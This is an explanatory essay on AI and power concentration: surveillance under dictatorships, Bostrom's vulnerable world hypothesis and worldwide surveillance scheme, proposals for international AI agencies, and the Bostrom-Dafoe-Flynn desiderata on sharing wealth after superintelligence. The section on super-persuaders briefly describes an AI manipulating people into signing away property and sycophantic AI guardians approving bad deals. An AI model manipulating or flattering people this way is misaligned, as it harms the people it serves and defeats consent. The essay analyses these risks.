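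A detector of disloyalty would have to be very accurate to avoid accusing many loyal people. If a ruler tested 1,000 officers, five of whom were plotting against him, with a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time, it would probably catch four or five of the plotters but also accuse about 100 loyal officers. Dismissing everyone it accused would remove about a tenth of his officers and might give the rest a reason to plot.

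The same machine would be much more useful after ordinary surveillance had narrowed the search. If the ruler already had 20 suspects, including the five plotters, the machine would wrongly accuse only one or two people. A mediocre lie detector could therefore be dangerous, mainly in a state that already watches its people closely. That is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but none of these studies tested whether lie detection has helped any regime survive.

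### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

Dafoe's best argument was that autonomous weapons would free a ruler from depending on soldiers who might refuse to fire. The closest thing to supporting evidence in these studies is Beraja and colleagues' finding that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some of the people who watch the streets, but it did not replace anyone who might be ordered to shoot at a crowd.

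After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed cameras with AI to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. In January 2026, the regime came close to falling when millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived through "extreme violence" rather than technology. It used live ammunition and brought in foreign Shia militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

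If Iran's leaders brought in foreigners because they doubted their own troops, they had the problem Dafoe described and used a very old solution. Eight years after Dafoe judged AI good enough to solve that problem, a government fighting to survive still needed men who were willing to kill. Neither Iran nor China is a documented case of a regime depending less on its soldiers because it had autonomous weapons, so this claim too is untested.

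### Tools for citizens

Dafoe also hoped that AI might help citizens reach decisions together. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested one version of this idea with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in April and May 2023. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts statements for the whole group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The system then offers the group a statement, the members criticise it, and the system writes a new one.

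The participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators a little more than 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a modest lead over the 50 per cent expected if both were equally good. Perhaps more important, groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the first statements gave majority and minority views roughly their proper weight, and that the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more. So there was little sign that the machine produced agreement by ignoring people who disagreed.

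Later work has found obstacles. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Taking part also takes time, because although the machine can combine thousands of opinions, each person still has to write one, read the results and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but citizens would have to trust whoever built and ran their representatives, which in a dictatorship might well be the state.

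*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people reason with each other freely. This objection matters more under an authoritarian government. An opposition movement needs its members to agree with each other and to keep disagreeing with the government, and a ruler could use such a system to weaken that disagreement.

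The experiment shows that AI can help strangers in a democracy find common ground. It provides little evidence about whether they could use that agreement against a government that refused to listen, and the idea is untested as a defence against a lasting tyranny.

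## Why did the same authors also see concentrated power as a possible safeguard?

Dafoe feared rulers whom nobody could remove, yet in the same agenda he considered letting one power take charge of the world. In section 6.4, on avoiding or ending a race to build advanced AI, he discussed treaties and international agencies, then asked whether one or several of the competitors could carry out a unilateral "stabilization" of the world without risking catastrophe. He referred readers to a later part of the agenda for the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon", a power that dominates all the others. That part is about good institutions and doesn't mention a hegemon. But in section 8 he wrote that preventing new extreme risks might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and a ready ability to shut them down. He thought several cooperating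 powers might manage this, but that it "may require concentration of power and authority".

### A power held in reserve

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) listed "conditional stabilization" as a desirable property of AI policy. If the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, they wanted someone to take drastic measures in time to prevent it. These might include setting up a singleton, watching the whole world intensively, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology and knowledge. They also suggested that it could be better to develop AI in a way that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

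The condition limits when an actor may use this power, but the actor must already have the means to overrule everyone else in order to step in at the last moment. It would also have to judge whether the emergency was real, and Bostrom and colleagues did not say who could stop an actor that was mistaken or lying.

A few pages later, they warned that whoever gained a decisive strategic advantage might determine the entire future, and that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of elites or the public. Yet they asked only that policies keep the concentration of power from being "unnecessarily large", which permits as much concentration as the emergency requires.

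### The argument in five steps

None of these authors wrote out the whole argument in order, but one can assemble it from their texts.

1. Actors who race to build powerful AI will neglect safety.
2. Some future technologies may let a small group destroy civilisation, or give states strong reasons to do so.
3. Voluntary cooperation may fail or come too late.
4. A central authority with enough power could prevent these disasters even when voluntary cooperation fails.
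5. That authority would be less dangerous than the disasters it prevents.

If all this is true, humanity has good reason to want such an authority. The authors argued for most of these claims, but gave almost no argument that the authority would be the lesser danger.

Dafoe thought that competitors in a race would be tempted to sacrifice safety as well as democracy. A company that spends six months testing its system may lose to one that doesn't. He thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, presumably because a leader with a comfortable margin can be more careful. If so, he wrote, leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others. This is a reason to concentrate power even without a world government. But Dafoe wasn't sure the claim about margins was right, and he cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which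 a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

### A vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bostrom published in 2019, gave the fullest treatment of the danger from small groups. It compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one, and Bostrom attributed the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

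Bostrom illustrated this with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagined that anyone could instead make a bomb with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments, confiscate glass and execute people who hid batteries. In the version he called optimistic, they do much of this, but people still destroy many cities and abandon others.

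Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have many different motives, and a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defined devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, though he did not claim that it was true.

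The table shows the four kinds of vulnerability that he distinguished.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | Constant surveillance in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do something devastating | Whichever side launches its missiles first survives | A world authority that can disarm states |
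| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage | Emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | A world authority that makes every state comply |
| 0 | Everyone acts in good faith, but a technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Bostrom put the race to superintelligence in type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

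He considered gentler remedies before turning to surveillance. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, he thought, because civilisation would stagnate permanently. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help less than one might expect. He guessed that halving their number would cut the risk from type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reasoning was that nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. It might take one attacker to devastate civilisation, or ten, or a thousand, and he treated each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Suppose that one person in a million would attack, which is about 7,600 people worldwide. Halving that number helps only if devastation would take between 3,800 and 7,600 attackers. On these assumptions the risk falls by

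log 2 / log 7,600 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent.

### Surveillance for $140 a year

Bostrom therefore described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends any that seem suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. Other people and other software watch the officers for abuse.

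Bostrom wrote that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of its output. For 7.6 billion people, the annual cost would be about $1.06 trillion. Bostrom and colleagues give world output in 2017 as $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The cost is 1.3 per cent of the first figure and 0.8 per cent of the second, so his claim is true only if he meant the adjusted figure. He also thought the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

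At that price, the surveillance system would have $140,000 a year for every thousand people to cover equipment, data and staff. That might pay for a few officers working in shifts, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Dafoe had worried that machines would free rulers from depending on people who might refuse orders. Bostrom's scheme would still depend on such people, but only a small number of them.

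Bostrom thought that full protection would require both surveillance inside each country and a world authority able to make every state comply. Otherwise, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, could be where someone releases a virus that kills billions. A superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis, even if some of its means were illegitimate. He made clear that he was only describing what would satisfy the hypothesis, and that people might want legitimacy for other reasons.

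### Why not simply agree?

Neither author expected voluntary agreement to be easy. Dafoe listed conditions that make international cooperation more likely:

- both sides think they have much to gain from an agreement;
- they already trust each other;
- they agree on what counts as compliance;
- each can check quickly and publicly that the other is complying;
- neither would suffer much if the other cheated;
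- neither has much reason to cheat.

He thought AI looked unpromising on the last four. A state can count a rival's missile silos from a satellite, but it can't easily see what software the rival is training. He was more hopeful about the first two, because fear of extinction might give both sides a strong interest in an agreement, and because China and the West were on better terms than the parties to earlier arms races. He wrote this in 2018, in an agenda that also mentioned the trade war between China and the United States.

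Bostrom's evidence came from the Cold War. Both superpowers knew they might destroy each other by accident, and they could have greatly reduced the danger by giving up most of their nuclear weapons, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Governments might have less time with a new technology. Someone could read a biology paper, work out how to misuse it, and publish the method the same week, leaving governments hours or days to respond. He concluded that the means of control might have to exist before anyone knew which threat they would be needed for.

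Dafoe set out four models for an international agency that could help to end a race, each more powerful than the one before.

1. A safety agency sets standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means. Dafoe thought this was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
2. An agency like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects, rules on violations, and authorises states to impose sanctions.
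3. An agency has enough power of its own to enforce the rules.
4. An agency controls the dangerous technology itself. It develops AI outside the control of the great powers and has a monopoly on it.

He called the last model an "Atomic Development Authority", after American proposals of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Those proposals failed, and he asked what one could learn from them.

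An agency that only sets standards or authorises sanctions couldn't become a tyranny on its own, because states keep the means of force. But a monopoly on the most important military technology would give an agency something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which would make tyranny possible. Dafoe wanted the designers of such an agency to take great care to reassure powerful states and to "ensure competence and good motivation", but one director's good motives wouldn't protect against the next director.

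In section 8, Dafoe listed protections, from elections to federalism, against both totalitarian capture and the opposite danger, tyranny of the majority. Some of them work mainly against one danger. Elections can remove a would-be dictator, but they also let a majority vote to persecute a minority, which courts and constitutional rights are meant to prevent. A world agency with a monopoly would have trouble guarding against either danger, because federalism depends on states or provinces keeping some power of their own, and the monopoly is meant to take the decisive power away from states.

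The danger from majorities is especially clear in Bostrom's proposal. He wanted governments to be able to suppress, with extreme reliability, whatever a very large majority strongly condemns. He had mass murder in mind, but in many times and places very large majorities have also strongly condemned religious dissent and homosexuality, and the people they condemned survived by hiding from the authorities. Bostrom acknowledged that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on every part of life.

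### Objections and replies

Bostrom said he would discuss the drawbacks only briefly because people already knew them well. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people who thought their every word was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A harmful ideology that captured a world government might also end political progress, much as he had feared a bad singleton might.

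The writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that a surveillance system can be dangerous even if today's government behaves well. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home, which officials switch on only with a warrant and use lawfully for years. The cameras would be hard to remove, and eventually someone might turn them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence. Bostrom agreed. He called a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and said that building one creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

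His main reply was that engineers could divide the keys to the system among several independent bodies and show officials only the information they needed. He thought there might be no fundamental technical obstacle to this, though he did not know how likely anyone was to achieve it. But the safeguard conflicts with his point about speed. If the authorities have only hours to act, they may not have time to get every body's permission, and one stubborn or corrupt body could block them. If the designers let the authorities skip this step in an emergency, a ruler could get around the safeguard by declaring one.

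Bostrom also replied that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it could prevent a worse system from being built in a crisis. That is possible, but a crisis government might take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. His reply works only if removing the safeguards would be harder than building a new system.

A practical objection is that the software would accuse too many people, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argued about dictators who try to predict rebellion. Bostrom thought that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To stay within that ratio if one person in a million is a plotter, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. But an officer in the Panopticon usually begins by asking for an explanation and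 has live video to check, so most false alarms would annoy someone for a few minutes rather than put them in prison for years.

The scientist Michael Nielsen took the hypothesis seriously but wanted a different answer to it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so with a little extra oxygen and an intense spark, someone could start a fire that spread across the sands. The inhabitants would have no idea they were in danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and humanity might be in a similar position.

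Nielsen had long believed that people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only its obviously harmful uses. The hypothesis made him doubt that this would always be right, but he wanted whatever replaced it to keep most of the benefits of liberal values and institutions. Markets produce too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He therefore suggested changing what markets reward, for example by taxing AI companies for the harm their systems cause, so that it would be profitable to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. He also proposed looking for a kind of surveillance that was "provably beneficial".

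Nielsen also pointed out that whether a technology is catastrophic depends partly on the world around it. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for instance, depends on how well people's immune systems respond. This suggests that societies could sometimes make themselves safer by improving defences such as vaccines or air filters, instead of watching everyone. Bostrom also favoured such defences, along with closer checks on biology laboratories, and thought these partial measures might be a sensible place to start. But he denied that they would always be enough, because there may never be a good defence against some weapons. Neither of them could know the facts about future technology that would settle the disagreement.

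### Did they weigh one danger against the other?

These authors did not say how to weigh the safety that concentrated power might bring against its dangers, although Dafoe came close to asking for such a judgment. In section 7 of his research agenda, he described security (including AI safety and conditional stabilisation) and autonomy (including freedom, continuity and national sovereignty) as crucial principles that were in tension. In section 8 he asked for the "least infringing" arrangements that could stabilise the world. He did not say how much freedom he would give up for safety, and he described this part of the agenda as its least developed. In the desiderata paper, he and his co-authors put stabilisation under "efficiency" and the concentration of power under "allocation". They gave neither a weight because they wanted their conclusions to appeal to people with different values.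 Bostrom wrote in 2019 that he offered no judgment on the overall balance, though he added that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting".

Suppose that worldwide surveillance lowers the chance of a devastating attack by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent world tyranny by 1 point. The surveillance is then worth having only if the tyranny would be less than ten times as bad as the attack. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, such as the death of 15 per cent of the population. By the standard he set in 2002, a permanent world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, and so perhaps far more than ten times as bad.

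The answer could be different if the attack would kill everyone. Bostrom defined a version of his hypothesis for that case, but used a lower threshold for most of his paper because he thought people would reasonably accept much more surveillance to avoid disasters well short of extinction. They would probably accept it if they could end the surveillance afterwards.

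## How did the Oxford authors think wealth and power should be allocated after superintelligence?

In the desiderata paper, Bostrom and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would arrive this century, replace almost all human labour and make the economy grow far faster. They asked how these circumstances should change the policies that people already favour, whatever those are, but did not say what a fair society would look like.

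### A direction from every starting point

Bostrom and colleagues called their method a "vector field". In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political view, and the arrow shows which way someone with that view should move if superintelligence is coming. They chose this over the more common methods of defending a single ethical theory or assuming several theories in turn and working out what follows from each.

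Their example is economic equality. Let X be the emphasis that someone thinks states should give to equality today. The claim is that, in the special circumstances of superintelligence, the same person should give it the emphasis f(X). In the simplest case f adds a constant:

f(X) = X + c.

Suppose that a libertarian gives equality 1 point out of 10, a socialist gives it 8, and c is 1. The libertarian should move to 2 and the socialist to 9. They disagree as much as before, but both now have a reason to support a little more equality. If f multiplied X instead of adding c to it, someone who started at zero would stay there. The function might also change what people mean by equality. Once nobody lacked food or medicine, for instance, differences in income might matter less and differences in political influence more. Bostrom and colleagues kept the example abstract and gave no value for c.

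The method is useful only if f has a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table". The paper also excludes advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, if superintelligence gave two rivals stronger reasons to harm each other, the general advice would be to attack each other more, which would leave both worse off.

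Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn added the vector field in a later version of their paper. The 2016 version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, already listed considerations that deserve extra weight in AI policy, but its abstract does not use the term. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary posted on the discussion site LessWrong, the first version only alluded to the idea. The summary's writer wondered whether the authors had added it because readers kept treating the paper as an ordinary argument about values. The authors also became more cautious about their premise. In 2016 they wrote that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century", while the later abstract calls it a "speculative prospect".

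The writer of the notes understood the method to mean that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that it also needs facts to matter to people in a shared way. If one person cares mostly about what individuals consume and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may affect their views in largely unrelated ways. This is a real weakness in the method, and it casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions about inequality.

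The desiderata fall into four groups: efficiency (how much there is to share), allocation (who gets it), population (which new beings people create, including digital minds) and process (how people make decisions). Under allocation, Bostrom and colleagues listed universal benefit, continuity, and epsilon-magnanimity, the principle that the powerful should satisfy widely acceptable values whenever this would take only a minute fraction of total resources.

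### Paying people for the risk

Bostrom and colleagues concluded that fairness requires the developers of superintelligence to share its benefits with everyone if things go well. The argument uses the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, its developers are risking her life without asking her. The danger to her is a risk externality, meaning a risk that falls on outsiders.

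They suggested extending the idea to other dangerous activities as a "Risk Compensation Principle". Normally someone who injures you pays afterwards, but this fails when the victim is dead or the culprit can't afford the damages. In those cases it would be better to compensate people for being exposed to the risk, whether or not the harm occurs. They also warned that an inventor who has to pay for the risks he creates, but gets no credit for the good he does to strangers, may give up useful experiments.

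How much would the girl be owed? The paper gives no figure, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the chance that the project kills her, and let g be the improvement in the rest of her life if it succeeds, as a fraction of what that life would otherwise be worth to her. She breaks even when

(1 − p)(1 + g) = 1, so g = p / (1 − p).

To make up for a 10 per cent risk, a person's life has to become about 11 per cent better, and for a 50 per cent risk, twice as good. Bostrom and colleagues first said that she should get a "commensurate portion" of the benefits, which suggests a calculation like this. But their final list gives everyone only "some share", which a developer could satisfy by giving each person a dollar.

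The Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) discusses a similar idea from the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles meant to help AI benefit as many people as possible. The argument from risk is stricter about who must benefit, because it gives everyone a company endangers a claim to compensation, including people who are hard to reach. A company that tries to benefit as many people as possible may leave those people out.

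The principle of universal benefit would compensate the girl but give her no say in whether anyone builds the machine. A world dictator who paid everyone generously would fully satisfy the principle, so it does not by itself prevent the concentration of power.

### Concentration and permutation

Bostrom and colleagues distinguished two ways in which superintelligence could change the distribution of wealth and power. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequally distributed. At the extreme, one nation, organisation or person owns and controls everything. Permutation means that people's future position depends less on their present one. At the extreme, the two have no correlation or even a negative one, in which case those at the top tend to end up at the bottom.

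Either can happen without the other. The table shows possible percentage shares for three people who together own everything.

| | Richest today | Middle today | Poorest today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Concentration only | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Permutation only | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 90 |

The authors claimed only that both were more likely to become extreme during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that either was likely. They admitted that they couldn't fully justify even this claim, and offered four mechanisms as illustrations.

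The most familiar is that machines replace workers, so more income goes to the owners of capital, as Dafoe also argued in his agenda. Suppose that the richest tenth of a country receives 30 per cent of all wages and 60 per cent of all income from capital. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, the richest tenth gets

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 per cent of the total.

If wages fall to 10 per cent of national income, it gets 57 per cent, even though nobody has bought or sold anything. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues added that this could also make the new ranking more permanent. Parents can pass on shares to their children more reliably than talent, and if medicine greatly extended people's lives, they could keep their shares.

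Another mechanism is a decisive strategic advantage for whoever controls the first superintelligence, or for the machine itself. Only this one of the four mechanisms leads directly to the extreme case of a single owner of everything. It requires a very large first-mover advantage, which the authors expected only "in some scenarios", and even then the result depends on what the winner decides to do.

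Rapid technical change could also ruin some people and enrich others at random. The usual protection is to own a little of everything, but the paper gives several reasons this might fail. A pension fund can't easily buy part of a secretive private company. A country that depends on one industry can't quickly move into another. By the time investors notice a new kind of asset, it may already have gained most of its value. And a gambler who bets everything on the right technology can overtake even a perfectly diversified investor. Military power could change hands in the same way.

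The last mechanism is political. If automated surveillance frees a regime from needing wider support, its members can keep more of the country's output for themselves. The authors cite *The Dictator's Handbook* by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, who argue that rulers stay in office by rewarding the people whose support they need. If machines reduce the number of officers a ruler needs from 1,000 to 50, he can keep most of the money he would have paid them. Dafoe's argument about soldiers was that automation could make a ruler safer. By this argument, it could also make him richer.

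*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made the same claim about entrenched regimes, describing the shift of power from the public to elites and leaders in almost the same words as Dafoe. Like 80,000 Hours, it also argued that AI could help a dictatorship outlive its leader, a possibility Bostrom and colleagues did not discuss.

The writer of the LessWrong notes thought the points about allocation would apply to any technological revolution. That seems right about capital and about random gains and losses, since power looms enriched factory owners and ruined hand weavers. But industrial Britain never controlled the whole world, and every nineteenth-century government needed clerks and soldiers to rule.

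### Insurance before anyone knows who wins

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, wealth or talents. Bostrom and colleagues observed that humanity is partly behind a real veil, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, when or where. This uncertainty gives people a reason to agree in advance to share the resulting wealth and power.

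Wealth has diminishing returns, which gives rivals a reason to share it. Suppose two rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 units of wealth, and each values wealth at its square root. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each of them. An equal split is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both prefer to share.

The paper recommends an "insurance-like scheme" but doesn't say who would run it or how. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes more specifically that governments tax AI companies, put part of the money into a fund that owns shares in them, and pay the dividends to the public. A national fund would pay nothing to the girl in Azerbaijan unless her country had AI companies to tax, but a more radical version, which all human beings would own jointly, would include her.

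The veil is also thinner than Rawls's, because Bostrom and colleagues conceded that some places are less likely than others to produce advanced AI. Suppose that one company has a 90 per cent chance of winning the 100 units and its rival has 10 per cent. The gamble is worth 9 to the leader, the same as a guaranteed 81 units, so it will refuse any smaller share. The gamble is worth 1 to the rival, so it will accept a single unit. Someone with no chance of winning has nothing to trade. Self-interest behind a thin veil therefore gives most to those who are already ahead, and a villager gets a share only because of the argument about risk.

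### The power lottery

Bostrom and colleagues made a similar argument about power. Most people, they wrote, would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of having no power at all. The expected number of lives is the same:

1 × 1 = 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Someone who cared only about that number would be indifferent. Let u(n) be the value someone puts on having power over n lives, with u(0) = 0. That person prefers certainty only if

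u(1) > 0.1 × u(10).

If u is the square root, certainty is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.3. If u is the square, so that each further life is worth more than the last, certainty is still worth 1 but the gamble is worth 10. So the argument gives people a reason to want power widely spread only if they are risk-averse about power. The authors said that "typical individuals" plausibly are. But the people who would have to agree to share power, those who fight their way to the top of a government or an AI company, may not be typical.

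The example also conflates losing control of your own life with failing to gain control of somebody else's. Most people might refuse the gamble because they want to run their own lives, whatever they think about ruling others. In that case the example supports personal rights better than it supports an equal share in government. The paper's modest conclusion is that people should keep a decent degree of control over their own lives and immediate circumstances, perhaps through inalienable rights, and a ruler nobody could vote out might still grant them that control.

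In support, the authors pointed to widespread agreement on human rights. Nearly every state had ratified the two main covenants, but the two countries most likely to lead in AI had each ratified only one. China had not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States had not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

Equal voting rights would be hard to preserve if voters could copy themselves. Bostrom and colleagues imagined digital minds that could vote and make thousands of copies that share their opinions. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let anyone who can pay for enough copies win elections. One form of unequal voting would make votes hereditary. A voter who creates a new person would split their vote with that person, so a family's total would never grow. That would stop people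 from buying elections, but it would also preserve the balance of power between families from the day the system began.

### Does continuity protect the rich?

The authors define continuity as having two parts. The first is that society should stay orderly enough for people to make and rely on deals, including social safety nets, while nobody knows who will win. The second is that concentration and permutation should not become unnecessarily large. The writer of the LessWrong notes took this as a call for policies that better sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power.

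That is partly right. In the table above, suppose that everyone becomes ten times richer. The shares are still 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so there has been neither concentration nor permutation, although the gap between the richest and the poorest is also ten times larger. Now suppose that the shares become 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Wealth is more equal and everyone has kept the same rank, so continuity allows this too. Continuity lets a government redistribute wealth, as long as the order does not change much, but gives the government no reason to do so.

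The objection to permutation more clearly benefits those at the top. Bostrom and colleagues distinguished two kinds of permutation. In one, people's expected wealth equals their present wealth, as in a lottery where the rich hold more tickets. In the other, everyone draws a name from an urn and takes that person's place. With the shares in the table, each of the three people would expect about 33 per cent from this draw, so the poorest would gain 23 points on average and the richest would lose 27.

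Bostrom and colleagues recognized that some poor people might gain if wealth were reshuffled. They replied that people who want to help the poor for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with the rich. This is a good reply to an altruist, but not to a poor person looking after her own interests, who has every reason to hope for a reshuffle and so to oppose continuity. In their discussion, they recommended continuity only to those who dislike such upheavals, whether on principle or because they expect to lose, but their final list omits this condition.

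They may have accepted the bias for practical reasons. They aimed to be somewhat neutral between common moral views and the "private interests amongst influential actors". Influential people have the most to lose from permutation and the best chance of blocking a plan that allows it.

The bias matters more for political power than for money. North Korea's leaders already hold nearly all the power in their country. Continuity is a reason to stop AI from making them stronger but not to remove them, and replacing them with other rulers would count as permutation. The authors could answer that they never meant their list to be complete, and that readers who oppose dictatorship today can go on opposing it. But if automated surveillance makes regimes harder to remove, as the authors thought it might, removing bad regimes before they have it becomes more urgent. The vector field was supposed to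 detect such changes in emphasis, but none of the desiderata covers this one.

A commenter on the LessWrong notes doubted that existing institutions could provide continuity. The commenter argued that developers who expect either immortality or extinction within five years will hardly fear prison, and that governments will matter after superintelligence only if somebody has programmed it to care about them. The commenter conceded that police could slow AI down by smashing all the processors. That suggests the law has more influence before superintelligence, while the machines still depend on hardware that the police can reach.

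### Super-persuaders

All these bargains assume that people can tell whether a deal is good for them. Bostrom and colleagues worried about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any opinion or agreement, unless that person had help from a similarly powerful AI. Consent makes many otherwise wrongful acts acceptable, such as taking someone's house. If an AI could get almost anyone to sign almost anything, a signature would no longer show that a deal was fair, and the AI's owner could acquire most of the world's property without breaking a law.

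The Oxford authors proposed protections like those for children and for adults with cognitive impairments. They suggested that perhaps consent should count only if the person had a qualified AI advisor, or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal.

The protection then depends on who controls the guardian. A company that sold both the persuader and the guardian would be on both sides of every deal. *Keep the Future Human* argues that people should not accept an AI assistant that manipulates them for a company's benefit, just as they should not accept a human assistant who secretly works for someone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that assistants could be sycophantic. A sycophantic guardian might approve whatever its user wanted, including something the persuader had just made them want. The paper also warns that if only a small group has superintelligent advice,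 other people may be unable to hold that group accountable. It therefore favours wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was not a super-persuader, and most of its effect had disappeared some months later. That doesn't help someone who has already signed a contract, but it suggests that making people wait could protect them without the need for a guardian. For example, a country that required two votes, held a year apart, to amend its constitution would give voters time to change their minds back.

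Bostrom and colleagues expected events to move very fast, so they thought it might be desirable to be able to change constitutions quickly and to impose worldwide arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate treaties. Such speed would also help anyone with a super-persuasive AI. As an alternative, they suggested slowing AI development so that ordinary procedures could keep up, which fits much better with their concern about consent.

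These ideas about decision-making seem to have changed most between the versions. According to the LessWrong notes, the 2016 paper had one desideratum for decision-making, "responsibility and wisdom", under the heading "Mode". By 2018 the heading was "Process" and there were three desiderata, covering wisdom and technical understanding, speed, and the ability to adapt old principles such as consent. The notes mention no change to the desiderata on allocation, but their writer did not compare the versions section by section.

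Bostrom and colleagues thought the principle of political participation might also need rethinking. They wrote that participation brings more information into decisions, makes decisions reflect many people's interests, may be good in itself, and may make decisions seem legitimate. But a superintelligent AI might gather the information better and learn people's preferences so well that nobody had to ask them. Voting might even come to look "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. They presented this as an illustration, not a recommendation.

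Their list leaves out the reason that matters most for tyranny: elections let people remove their rulers. Even if an AI knew exactly what every citizen wanted, whoever controlled it could ignore those wishes.

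## Would a dominant actor's generosity be enough, and could it be made binding?

After superintelligence, the world could be so rich that a ruler who ignored what people wanted could still keep all of humanity in comfort by being only slightly generous. This idea underlies the principle that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

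### How little would be enough?

Bostrom and colleagues derived the principle from a situation they called "cornucopia". They cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that cheap machines with human-level intelligence would plausibly be enough to increase world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years.

Their main example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone, together with superb healthcare and entertainment, all for 5 per cent of world output. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income would cost

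7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year.

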